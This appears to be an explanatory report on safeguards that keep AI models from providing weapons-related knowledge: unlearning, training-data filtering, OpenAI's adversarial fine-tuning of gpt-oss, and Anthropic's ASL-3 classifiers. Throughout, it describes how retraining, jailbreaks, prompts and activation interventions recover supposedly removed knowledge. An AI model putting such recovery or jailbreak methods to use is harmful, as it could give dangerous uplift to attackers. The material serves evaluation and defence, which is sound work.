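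Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods, including RMU. The facts came from a set of twentieth-century dates, MMLU questions, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. They divided the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, the ratio was at least 88 percent for every method, as long as unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact.

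Because the ratio counts lucky guesses, it slightly overstates the recovery. If the original model scored 60 percent after retraining (an invented figure), a ratio of 88 percent would put the unlearned model at about 53 percent. Measured from the 25 percent that guessing achieves, the recovery would be about 79 percent, which still means that most of the knowledge had remained in the model after unlearning.

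In one experiment, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the material it was supposed to preserve dropped to 25 percent. Retraining still brought back most of the dates, so the problem was not simply that the unlearning was too weak.

The results were different for facts that the researchers had only just taught the model. When they fine-tuned a model on invented people's birthdays and then made it unlearn them, the ratio was below 35 percent for two of the three methods. Tests that use freshly taught facts may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is. Deeb and Roger also warn that their test can reveal hidden knowledge without being able to prove that knowledge is gone, and that it works only for separate facts, not for a skill such as programming.

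A 2026 result also shows, without any retraining, that a model can score poorly on a test of knowledge it still has. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's activations while it runs. On Zephyr 7B, it lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.1 to 26.5 percent, slightly below RMU's score on the same model, and lowered the MMLU score by less than one point. Because the method never changes the weights, they must still contain all of the knowledge, yet the WMDP score is close to what guessing would produce. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, criticises methods that do change the weights for assuming that a question-and-answer test is enough to show what knowledge is left.

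RMU itself may work in much the same way. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* attributes much of RMU's effect to noise that the model adds when it detects a dangerous context. If so, RMU resembles refusal training more than its formula suggests, because the model recognises the subject and then responds with nonsense instead of refusing.

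Attackers can sometimes extract hidden knowledge without access to the weights. Deeb and Roger cite earlier work in which people jailbroke RMU models with handwritten prompts, although the models had resisted many automated attacks. *REBEL* (2026) reports that prompts alone recovered hazardous knowledge from several unlearned models that had scored close to 25 percent on WMDP.

How much knowledge can be recovered seems to depend on the unlearning method. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a forum post, describes an intervention on the activations that substantially raised the biology score of an RMU model and recovered 64 percent of the loss in a model unlearned with another method, NPO. Two other methods showed no confirmed recovery. That is mildly encouraging, but a model that withstands one kind of probe may fail against another. For example, Li and colleagues' linear probes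 had found almost nothing in RMU models.

### Objections that better unlearning would not answer

Barez and colleagues argue that even an unlearning method that removed everything it targeted would be a poor way to control what a model can do. They think unlearning suits narrower jobs, such as deleting one person's private data.

One reason is that much of the knowledge is dual-use, and no change to the weights can make it available to defenders but not attackers. Li and colleagues, like Greenblatt, would keep two models, serving the unlearned one to the public and the original to approved virologists and security professionals. The developer then has to rely on vetting and monitoring for the approved users.

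Recombination is harder to deal with, because an ability can depend on many harmless facts and general skills spread throughout the model. Barez and colleagues expect that a capable model could often work out a deleted piece from what remains. A low WMDP score would not rule this out, because the benchmark does not test whether a model can combine its knowledge into the steps needed to make a weapon. The problem probably gets worse as models get better at reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 could do little with the pieces, but a current model might derive the missing step. A user can also put the missing dual-use knowledge into the prompt, which the Frontier Model Forum notes can get around any method that limits what a model knows. An agent with web access may find a paper containing that knowledge by itself.

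Unlearning can also damage useful abilities in ways that are hard to predict. The loss of introductory virology is one measured example. Barez and colleagues add that removing knowledge of security flaws may make a model worse at avoiding them in the code it writes, and that other safeguards may depend on the deleted knowledge. In Anthropic's self-assessment, for instance, Claude judges whether its own conversation was dangerous, which would be difficult without knowledge of what makes it dangerous. A separate classifier could keep that knowledge, but this would require running another model. Barez and colleagues also suggest, without reporting an experiment that shows it, that a model that has lost one chemical route might propose another that is harder to detect.

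### Copying the behaviour into a new model

Later work has made more progress on hidden knowledge than on these objections. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) used distillation, which trains a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" model.

They first showed how little we can infer from a model's behaviour about what it still knows. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another on the English text alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were practically the same, even on Korean text, so it seemed to have unlearned Korean perfectly. But when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, because some of its Korean had survived in the weights.

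A student that started from random weights and imitated the same English-only teacher learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher did. It had been trained only on the teacher's outputs, which contained no Korean.

In practice, developers don't have a teacher model that never learned the dangerous material. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning to a model and distilled the result into a fresh one. The student was much harder to retrain than the unlearned model, and sometimes almost as hard to retrain as a model trained without the unwanted data. Faults in the teacher also carried over to the student. In a test of unlearning multiplication and division, a model treated with RMU kept only 62 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80 percent for another method, and distillation worked less well after RMU.

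Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computation, so the team developed a compromise called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are (1 − *α*)*θ* + *αβN*, where *θ* is the unlearned weights, *N* is random noise, *β* scales the noise, and *α* runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (only noise). This *α* is unrelated to the one in RMU. More damage removes more hidden knowledge but takes more computation to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant to retraining as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80 percent of the computation and needing labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

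Those figures come from tests on language and arithmetic, and the language model had only 100 million parameters. The team found that UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP. For the developer of a leading model, 60 percent of a training run is still a very large expense. But developers often distil large models into cheaper ones anyway, and applying unlearning to the large model first would add little to that cost.

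Distillation does not solve the dual-use problem. If unlearning removed introductory virology from the teacher model, the student will not learn it either. The student will still learn the ordinary chemistry and reasoning that the teacher kept, and it could combine them to reconstruct dangerous knowledge.

Results from 2026 on methods without distillation are mixed. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested well-known unlearning methods by retraining the models on some WMDP biology questions and then asking them held-out ones. None of the methods prevented the knowledge from returning once the researchers had tried enough learning rates (the size of each training step). A defence that works against a few training settings may therefore fail when testers try more.

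That study covered only methods with publicly available models, so it left out a recent technique called CIR. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) ran Deeb and Roger's test on combinations of CIR with other unlearning methods, using Llama 3.1 8B. CIR combined with RMU scored 28.0 percent on WMDP cybersecurity after unlearning, but 50.5 percent after retraining. Another combination, which included the paper's own technique, rose only from 22.8 to 26.4 percent on WMDP biology. The two results concern different subjects, so the gap between them does not measure how much the new technique contributes. Even so, a score near 25 percent after retraining is much better evidence of removal than the same score before it. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders had tried to break the method using their own settings.

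### What a low score is worth

When a developer runs the model behind an API, a WMDP score near 25 percent shows that a user who asks plainly will probably learn little dangerous information from it. This could help with a safety commitment, because an attacker now needs a prompt that recovers the knowledge as well as one that gets past the refusals and classifiers. But the score can't rule out a prompt that recovers the knowledge. Red-teamers would have to look for one, using the open-ended questions that a weapons project would raise. Some of them should be able to give the model documents and web access, since the standard WMDP test provides neither.

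Even the claim about plain questions has a margin of error. A score of exactly 25 percent on the 1,273 biology questions has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2.4 points either way. The model could therefore still know the answers to about 3 percent of the questions, or about 40, and how much that matters depends on which questions they are.

Customers who fine-tune a model through the API might restore unlearned knowledge, even by accident. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that a little training on harmless, unrelated data can bring it back. Li and colleagues suggest that the developer can repeat the unlearning after each customer's training, before serving the model. The developer would then have to test every customized model again, and Barez and colleagues warn that repeated unlearning weakens a model's other abilities. The Frontier Model Forum still classes unlearning as exploratory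 and reports that developers rely more on safeguards they apply after deployment.

Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so its score on the day of release is almost no evidence of whether the developer has kept its commitment. The score that matters is the one after the most effective retraining that testers can devise, over many settings. Because retraining on enough dangerous text will teach the subject to any model, testers also need to compare the result with a model of the same size that never saw the material, like Lee and colleagues' English-only model. If the unlearned model relearns the subject no faster than the comparison model learns it, attackers gain roughly what their own documents contain. If it relearns much faster, the released weights still contain the knowledge.

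## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Data filtering tries to keep knowledge of a dangerous subject out of a model's weights by removing the relevant documents before pretraining begins. If the model is never trained on the subject, its weights hold no hidden knowledge for retraining to bring back. A fair test of this method takes a lot of compute, because researchers have to train the same model from scratch at least twice, with and without the documents.

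In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left dangerous biology knowledge out of the training data. The team came from the University of Oxford, the AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds and studies open models. They wanted a safeguard for open-weight models because existing safeguards failed within several hundred steps of retraining.

### How the filter worked

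The filter had to run on more than 400 million documents, so it starts with a word search, which takes almost no compute. It checks each document for about 6,000 terms that rarely appear outside discussions of biological threats. The team had a language model draw these terms from 24,453 papers that accompany WMDP, the benchmark of proxy knowledge that unlearning researchers also use. About 91 percent of documents contained too few of the terms to need a closer look and went straight into the training data.

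A small classifier can then identify which of the remaining documents to remove. The team trained it on about 198,000 examples, including harmless biology papers, so that it would not reject a page just for advising people to cover their coughs. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, and the classifier used 0.83 percent as much computation as training a model.

The filtered models depended on the classifier less than this suggests. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of specialised and instructive material. For both kinds of filtered model, the team filtered the web text with the word list alone, which removed 8.42 percent of documents. In the second phase, the "strong filter" again used only the word list and removed 9.36 percent, while the "weak filter" also used the classifier and removed 4.96 percent.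 The team replaced the removed material with documents that contained listed terms but that the classifier had approved, to keep the share of science about the same.

All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens with the same settings. Each run took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Only the data differed, so the team could attribute any gap in knowledge to the filter. The team needed to train all the models from scratch because an existing model would already have learned the subject, and a comparison with somebody else's model would have mixed the effect of the filter with differences in size, data and training method.

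### What the filtered models knew

The unfiltered model scored about 50 percent on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gives 25 percent. But O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46 percent, so a model could do well without knowing any biology. They made two stricter tests. For the first, they dropped the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In the second, which has 1,076 questions, the model rates each answer separately, so it cannot compare the options.

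On the first test, the filtered models scored well below the unfiltered model but somewhat above models with circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training that, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text. On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Before any retraining, filtering was therefore about as good as the best alternative, but no better.

Filtering did little harm to the model's other abilities. The team saw no overall loss on tests of common sense, reading and non-biological subjects. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary for general readers, reports a slight drop on the academic exam MMLU with the strong filter. EleutherAI was surprised that removing so much text did so little damage and concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

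The team tested knowledge of harmless biology with school and college questions, but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with WMDP. The results therefore don't show whether filtering preserves knowledge of introductory virology, which RMU damaged badly.

### Ten thousand steps of retraining

The team then attacked its own models by retraining them on the WMDP papers for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The models protected by circuit breaking soon scored about as high as the unfiltered one. The filtered models also improved, but they still ended noticeably below an unfiltered model that had not been retrained. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtering was more than ten times as resistant to retraining as earlier safeguards.

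The difference was even clearer after further training on harmless text. Models with circuit breaking recovered their knowledge of biological threats after training on unrelated Wikipedia text. The filtered models showed no such recovery, as one would expect if they had never learned the material.

Retraining on 305 million tokens took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can manage 100 training steps can almost certainly manage thousands. They expect getting suitable documents to be the main obstacle. WMDP and its datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a good collection of truly dangerous material might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. That could be prohibitive for the malicious actor in Karnofsky's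 example, who has $50,000 and no relevant expertise, but not for a state. Nobody has established how good the documents need to be, so the estimate is weak support for a safety commitment.

The team also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats, but this worked badly. The models relearned the true facts slightly more slowly, but their scores on the proxy questions often rose. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the tests.

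### Information supplied in context

A filtered model can still use dangerous information given in its prompt. To test this, the team took 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each. Without the abstracts, the filtered models answered at close to chance. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model. A search tool could supply the same kind of text, so an agent with web access might make up for much of what the filter removed.

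Circuit breaking helped when the prompt included documents containing the answer, because it disrupts the model's handling of the subject even then. Combining it with filtering therefore protected against both plain questions and supplied documents. But no combination stopped an attacker who retrained the model and then gave it the documents, which anyone with the weights can do.

In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues played this down in a footnote, arguing that an attacker who can find the information with a search tool could read it without the model, so the model adds little. This is plausible for a chatbot that answers one question at a time, but much less so for an agent that can find fifty papers, work out which of them matter and apply them to a problem.

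In autumn 2026 O'Brien wrote that the paper had probably made filtering look too good, and that he should have put more effort into showing how it fails. He thought he had relied too heavily on what chatbots could do in the summer of 2025. He noted that AI agents running his experiments around the clock had helped him enormously, even though he already knew how to code. He now considers filtering insufficient for open-weight models and expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve. He thinks developers need a way to prevent a model from learning the dangerous material later or reasoning about it in context, and that gaps in the science are holding this up more than a lack of effort.

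His own results support this view. The experiment showed that filtering can keep knowledge out of a model's weights, and that an attacker who has the weights can put it back.

For a filtered model that stays on the developer's computers, the ability to use supplied documents could even be an advantage. EleutherAI suggests connecting such a model to a database of dual-use research only when the user is trusted. A vaccine laboratory could then use the model with that research, and the developer would not have to pay to train a second model. The developer would still need classifiers to stop other users from supplying the same papers through uploads or web search.

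### Mistakes in the filter

A filter can miss documents it should remove and remove harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a precision of 44 percent and a recall of 98 percent for the Deep Ignorance classifier. In a hypothetical training set with a million relevant documents, a filter with those rates would miss 20,000 of them and remove about 1.25 million harmless ones. Whether a model could learn the subject from the 20,000 remaining documents depends on what they contain and how quickly the model learns. Larger models tend to learn more from fewer examples.

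Some dangerous knowledge also appears in documents about other subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from French sentences quoted in them. Filtering out every French document would not have prevented this.

Anthropic found that a classifier can also do well on test documents but filter real training data poorly. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on machine-written test documents. It was too expensive to run on all the data, so the team tried using it as a second check after a smaller classifier. Models trained on the resulting data did slightly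 better on the harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered data, and the smaller classifier worked better alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

With that classifier, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities. Anthropic describes this as a 33 percent reduction, measured relative to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Corrected for lucky guesses, accuracy fell from about 12 percent to about 8 percent. The team left tests of retraining for later work.

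Karnofsky warned that correcting a filter after training means paying for the whole training run again. The alternative is to make the model unlearn the dangerous material the filter missed, but there are doubts about how well unlearning works.

### Harmless parts and harmful habits

Filtering has the same limit as unlearning: even a perfect filter leaves harmless material from which a capable model might infer the missing knowledge. The Deep Ignorance experiment provides almost no evidence about whether a leading reasoning model would do this. Its models had only 6.9 billion parameters, had no training as assistants, and were less capable than other open models of their size. The experiment tested them on multiple-choice questions about facts, not on planning an experiment or solving a problem over many steps.

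Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. In earlier studies, removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because toxicity is a tendency, which a model can pick up without any precise information. A laboratory technique consists of specific facts found in a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. If that's right, filtering could help meet a commitment about biological weapons but would help much less with one about harassment or fraud.

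### Filtering words, or reserving a place for them

Later methods change either how much text developers remove at a time or which part of the model learns from it. Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens, so a document about vegetable farming keeps its paragraphs on irrigation and loses only the phrase about a disease. They either let the model see the unwanted tokens without training it to predict them (masking) or replace the tokens with a blank marker (removal).

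They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured the effect of filtering by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. For the largest model, this was about a thirtieth of the computation the filtered model had used with document filtering, and less than one seven-thousandth with token removal. Both fractions shrank as the models got larger, so filtering became more effective. That is encouraging for developers of much larger models, although 1.8 billion parameters is still tiny.

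A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject even when that subject was filtered out of its training data. Rathi and Radford gave filtered and unfiltered models the same refusal training. The token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary ones, while the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learned to refuse whatever looked unfamiliar. But the filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer probably could not train such a model to refuse questions about one part of the removed subject and accept the rest.

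Shilov and colleagues, working with Anthropic, keep the dangerous text but control where the model stores what it learns from it. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), improves on an idea from *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024). The developer reserves a small part of the network for the dangerous subject. Text labelled as dangerous changes only the weights in that part. The developer turns that part off when the model trains on text labelled as harmless, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Text with no clear label can change any of the weights. At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

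SGTM handles labelling mistakes better than filtering does. Once the reserved part of the model has begun to specialise, an unlabelled dangerous document also tends to change mostly that part, so removing it also removes much of what the model learned from the document. In tests on bilingual children's stories, Shilov and colleagues found that SGTM removed Spanish more thoroughly than filtering whenever some of the Spanish text was unlabelled. They then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. SGTM struck a better balance than filtering between removing biology and retaining general knowledge, but required about 6 percent more computation.

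Both groups measured how much retraining it took to restore the lost knowledge, and compared the results with RMU.

| Method | Retraining text needed (RMU = 1) | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.5 | Medicine, 1.8 billion parameters |
| Token masking | 3 | Medicine, 1.8 billion parameters |
| Token removal | 13 | Medicine, 1.8 billion parameters |
| Filtering out biology articles | 6.5 | Biology, 254 million parameters |
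| Filtering out related sciences too | 7 | Biology, 254 million parameters |
| SGTM | 7 | Biology, 254 million parameters |

SGTM matched the strictest filter, which had also discarded articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The advantage of ordinary document filtering over RMU ranges from 1.5-fold to about 7-fold, so the tenfold gain in Deep Ignorance (over a different safeguard) may not carry over to other subjects and models. Rathi and Radford also found that, with every method, larger models needed less retraining in proportion to their original training, though RMU weakened fastest.

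*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), a more recent variant, applies the same idea to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router picks a few of many smaller networks, called experts, to process each token. The method moves dangerous knowledge into removable experts, while ordinary training lets the copies in the original experts decay. Because it starts from a model that already has the knowledge, it could spare a developer a full training run if the problem is discovered only after training. This also makes it a form of unlearning, so developers would need retraining tests to confirm that the old copies were gone.

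### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Most leading developers filter their training data to some extent, according to Rathi and Radford. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of them had published precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. EleutherAI attributes this secrecy to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits.

OpenAI came closest to an open test when it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company reused its GPT-4o filters to remove hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Halving the datasets seems to have achieved little, because the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way.

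Besides filtering the training data, OpenAI tested what a capable attacker could do with the model after release. It assumed the attacker had technical expertise and perhaps millions of dollars for computation, but could not train such a model from scratch. Using its own training methods, OpenAI first reduced the model's refusals to nearly zero without harming its abilities. It then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be as capable as possible in cybersecurity.

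OpenAI compared the results with its "High" capability threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The retrained model did worse overall than OpenAI o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below that threshold, though the two were about equal on SecureBio's biology tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. OpenAI also found that at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, and the company released the weights.

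This test is much more relevant to open-weight models than a score for the model as released. It combined retraining with web access, the kind of attack that defeated every Deep Ignorance model, and measured the capabilities the attacker would end up with. Its weakness is that it covers only the training methods and tools available in August 2025. Attackers can apply better ones to the same weights for years, and OpenAI can't withdraw the weights.

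The comparison with other open models is less reassuring. OpenAI did not retrain those models, so it probably underestimated their capabilities and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. That errs on the side of caution. But if every developer is allowed to release a model slightly better than the last open one, a series of small steps can take open models past a threshold, even if no single release seemed to cross it.

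### What has followed

Open models have since come closer to the leading closed ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. The institute warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models' growing cyber abilities. In July 2026, the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Moonshot had made the model available on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so outsiders had less than two weeks to influence an irreversible decision.

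AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot then removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement learning environments, while keeping general coding skills. The model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures.

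The filter thus doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the model still succeeded about four times in five. K3.1 Pro also outperformed its predecessor. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It may have met that aim, but it couldn't use this result to promise that users can't elicit dangerous cyber abilities. Hacking may be especially hard to filter out, since a model that writes and debugs software well already has many of the skills hacking requires.

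### Evidence that a model never learned something

A developer that relies on filtering has to show that the model's weights don't contain the dangerous knowledge and that users can't get the same help by supplying that knowledge themselves.

To show that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, the developer should start by measuring how many relevant documents the filter misses in samples of the real training data, because Anthropic's experience shows that artificial examples can mislead. The samples should cover every stage of training and every major language, as well as text written by other models. The developer also needs an unfiltered model for comparison. For a leading model, a second full training run would cost too much, but the developer could train filtered and unfiltered pairs at several smaller sizes and see whether the gap between them widens or narrows as size increases. Applying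 Deeb and Roger's retraining test to the finished model could reveal facts that the filter let through.

None of this evidence covers a user who supplies documents, so testers have to give the model papers and search tools, as they would with an unlearned model. A developer that runs the model itself can limit those tools and screen their results, so the tests can include these protections. For an open-weight model, testers have to assume that the attacker removes every protection, retrains the model with the money and skill that the commitment specifies, and then supplies the documents.

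Such a test is more useful if it compares people who have the documents and the model with people who have only the documents, rather than comparing results with chance. If the first group gets much further, the model provides uplift, even if it learned no dangerous facts in training.

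## How Anthropic and OpenAI judged their safeguards sufficient

Tests can measure what a safeguard stops, but someone has to decide whether that is enough to release the model. Anthropic made this decision for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI made it for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Each company wrote the rule it applied and judged for itself whether it had met that rule.

### What Anthropic took "robust" to mean

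Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 protections for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company applied them to Opus 4 as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had this ability. Anthropic (2026) later explained that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, but that those tests were too weak to settle the question. The company also supported a large laboratory trial, which gave an ambiguous result. Such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish, so waiting for proof would delay protections until the model had already been replaced.

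The deployment standard, "robust to persistent attempts to misuse", leaves much open to interpretation. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted version of an internal document, Anthropic interpreted it as requiring the company to identify the most likely paths by which a model could help individuals make and use such weapons, and to put "significant obstacles" in those paths. It considered but rejected stricter readings that would have required it to guard against unlikely paths as well or to stop every attempt. It argued that nobody can yet reliably quantify the risk, and that the policy's provisions for fixing jailbreaks quickly imply that some will succeed.

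The argument about repairs seems right, but it shows only that safeguards needn't be perfect. The standard also has seven specific criteria, and the one on red-teaming requires evidence that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. A patient attacker may get past a significant obstacle, so Anthropic's general reading of the standard looks less demanding than at least one of its criteria. The other six cover threat modelling, layers of defence, rapid repair, monitoring, trusted users and products that other companies host. Anthropic did not publish the details of its threat models or any of its evidence on hosted products, so outsiders can't check whether it met those two criteria.

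Most of Anthropic's case rests on its expectation that a non-expert attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If so, the main danger is a universal jailbreak that also leaves the model's answers accurate and detailed. Anthropic concedes that a novice might get a good plan in one short session and carry it out alone. It thinks sustained advice is far more likely to help, but it has no confident view of how likely one short session is to be enough.

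Anthropic had several layers of defence against such a jailbreak, none of which removed knowledge from the model. The first were Claude's refusal training and the real-time classifiers. Slower, more powerful classifiers then searched past conversations for jailbreaks. A bounty programme paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, so a skilled tester who needed 50 hours to find one could earn up to $520 an hour. Outside firms watched public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials. Once Anthropic knew of a jailbreak, it could often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days, though a fundamental weakness might take weeks or months to fix.

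### The evidence for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic tested the classifiers it was about to release on fixed sets of questions and attacks. VCT, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers practical virology.

| Test | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP questions or the model's answers | 64.6% |
| VCT questions or the model's answers | 72.3% |
| Material from Anthropic's own biology trial | 100% |
| 25 harmful biology questions in about 10,000 known jailbreak forms | 99.7% |
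| Successful attacks from an earlier bounty test | 98.3% |

The two low figures are less alarming than they look, because WMDP and VCT leave out the most dangerous questions and Anthropic didn't intend to block everything in them. The new classifiers missed 1.7 percent of the attacks from the bounty test, while the older system, which had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming, missed 6.9 percent. As with Astra's refusal rate, the comparison probably favours the newer system unfairly, because the attackers had aimed those prompts at an early version.

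Anthropic also tested how well it could fix a weakness in its safeguards. It divided about 16,000 red-team prompts by date, had language models write variations on the earlier half, and trained a new classifier on the results. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to make. It wrongly flagged 21.5 percent of one set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9 percent.

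The most direct evidence came from a trial with 24 people who had a scientific background but no experience in biology. They had up to 16 hours, over two or three days, to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight could use only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a safeguarded Claude model and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans and scored the group with the unguarded model significantly higher than the other two. The jailbreak group did about as well as the search-only group. The jailbreak got Claude to answer virology questions, but the answers seem to have lost most of their usefulness.

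This is the kind of comparison a safety commitment needs, but the trial was very small, with eight people in each group. A trial of that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about one and a half standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade the answers as much as this one did.

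### One day in every five to ten

Anthropic also made a testable forecast that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on 10–20% of days or fewer, which is at most 73 days a year.

Suppose that a weapons project takes 60 days and that each jailbreak lasts five days before Anthropic fixes it. The project then spans 12 five-day periods, each with a 10 to 20 percent chance of having a working jailbreak. The chance that none of them has one is between 0.8^12 and 0.9^12, or roughly 7 to 28 percent. Most attackers would therefore get in at some point, and the safeguards would help mainly by interrupting the advice. This could well be enough if new questions keep arising as experiments fail. It would do much less against someone who saves up questions and asks them all while the jailbreak works. (Anthropic adds that the available jailbreaks would probably degrade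 the answers, and that it would consider costlier measures if they turned out to be more common than it expected.)

In a footnote, Anthropic treats a period with a public jailbreak as less serious than any period when its output classifiers are down and harmful answers get out. It expected such lapses to be rare, and promised to check whether the classifiers were covering all its products. Yet one channel for contractors ran without bioweapon classifiers for 11 months. The added risk was probably modest, because contractors are fewer than the general public and more is known about them, but Anthropic had not accounted for a gap that long in its forecast.

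Anthropic judged several other routes unlikely: finding a jailbreak alone or buying one, hijacking a trusted account, stealing the model's weights, and asking a series of harmless-looking questions. It gives reasons for these judgements but few measurements. It also accepted weaker protection against attackers who need only a little help, and against approaches to weapons other than the ones it had studied. The first exception has probably become harder to justify as models have improved.

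### Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy

In February 2026 Anthropic restructured the policy behind these decisions. Earlier versions required a set of safeguards for each capability threshold. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from the more ambitious measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic reports that the ASL-3 standard proved feasible at reasonable cost and that it has kept improving those safeguards. The difficulty was with the higher levels, which it had left largely undefined.

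Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But the thresholds were ambiguous, and a company that isn't sure whether its own model is dangerous can't argue strongly that others should act. Governments also moved slowly, and policy shifted towards competitiveness. A single company may also be unable to provide some of the protections the higher levels require. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

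The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of non-binding goals on which it grades its own progress. One goal is to develop a red-teaming method that outperforms the hundreds of participants in its bounty programme. Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report that assesses overall risk by considering capabilities, threats and safeguards together. The report must describe any gaps between what the company does and what it recommends to the industry. In certain circumstances, Anthropic must appoint outside experts without major conflicts of interest to read the report with few or no redactions and review it publicly. When Anthropic announced the policy, none of its models required such a review yet, though it was running pilots.

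Anthropic credits its old policy with pushing it to develop the classifiers it needed to comply with ASL-3. The obvious objection to the new policy is that a company is under much less pressure to meet a goal when missing it only means giving itself a poor grade. A critic could add that a conditional promise matters most when it becomes hard to keep, and that Anthropic rewrote this one before its models reached the levels at which keeping it would have been hard.

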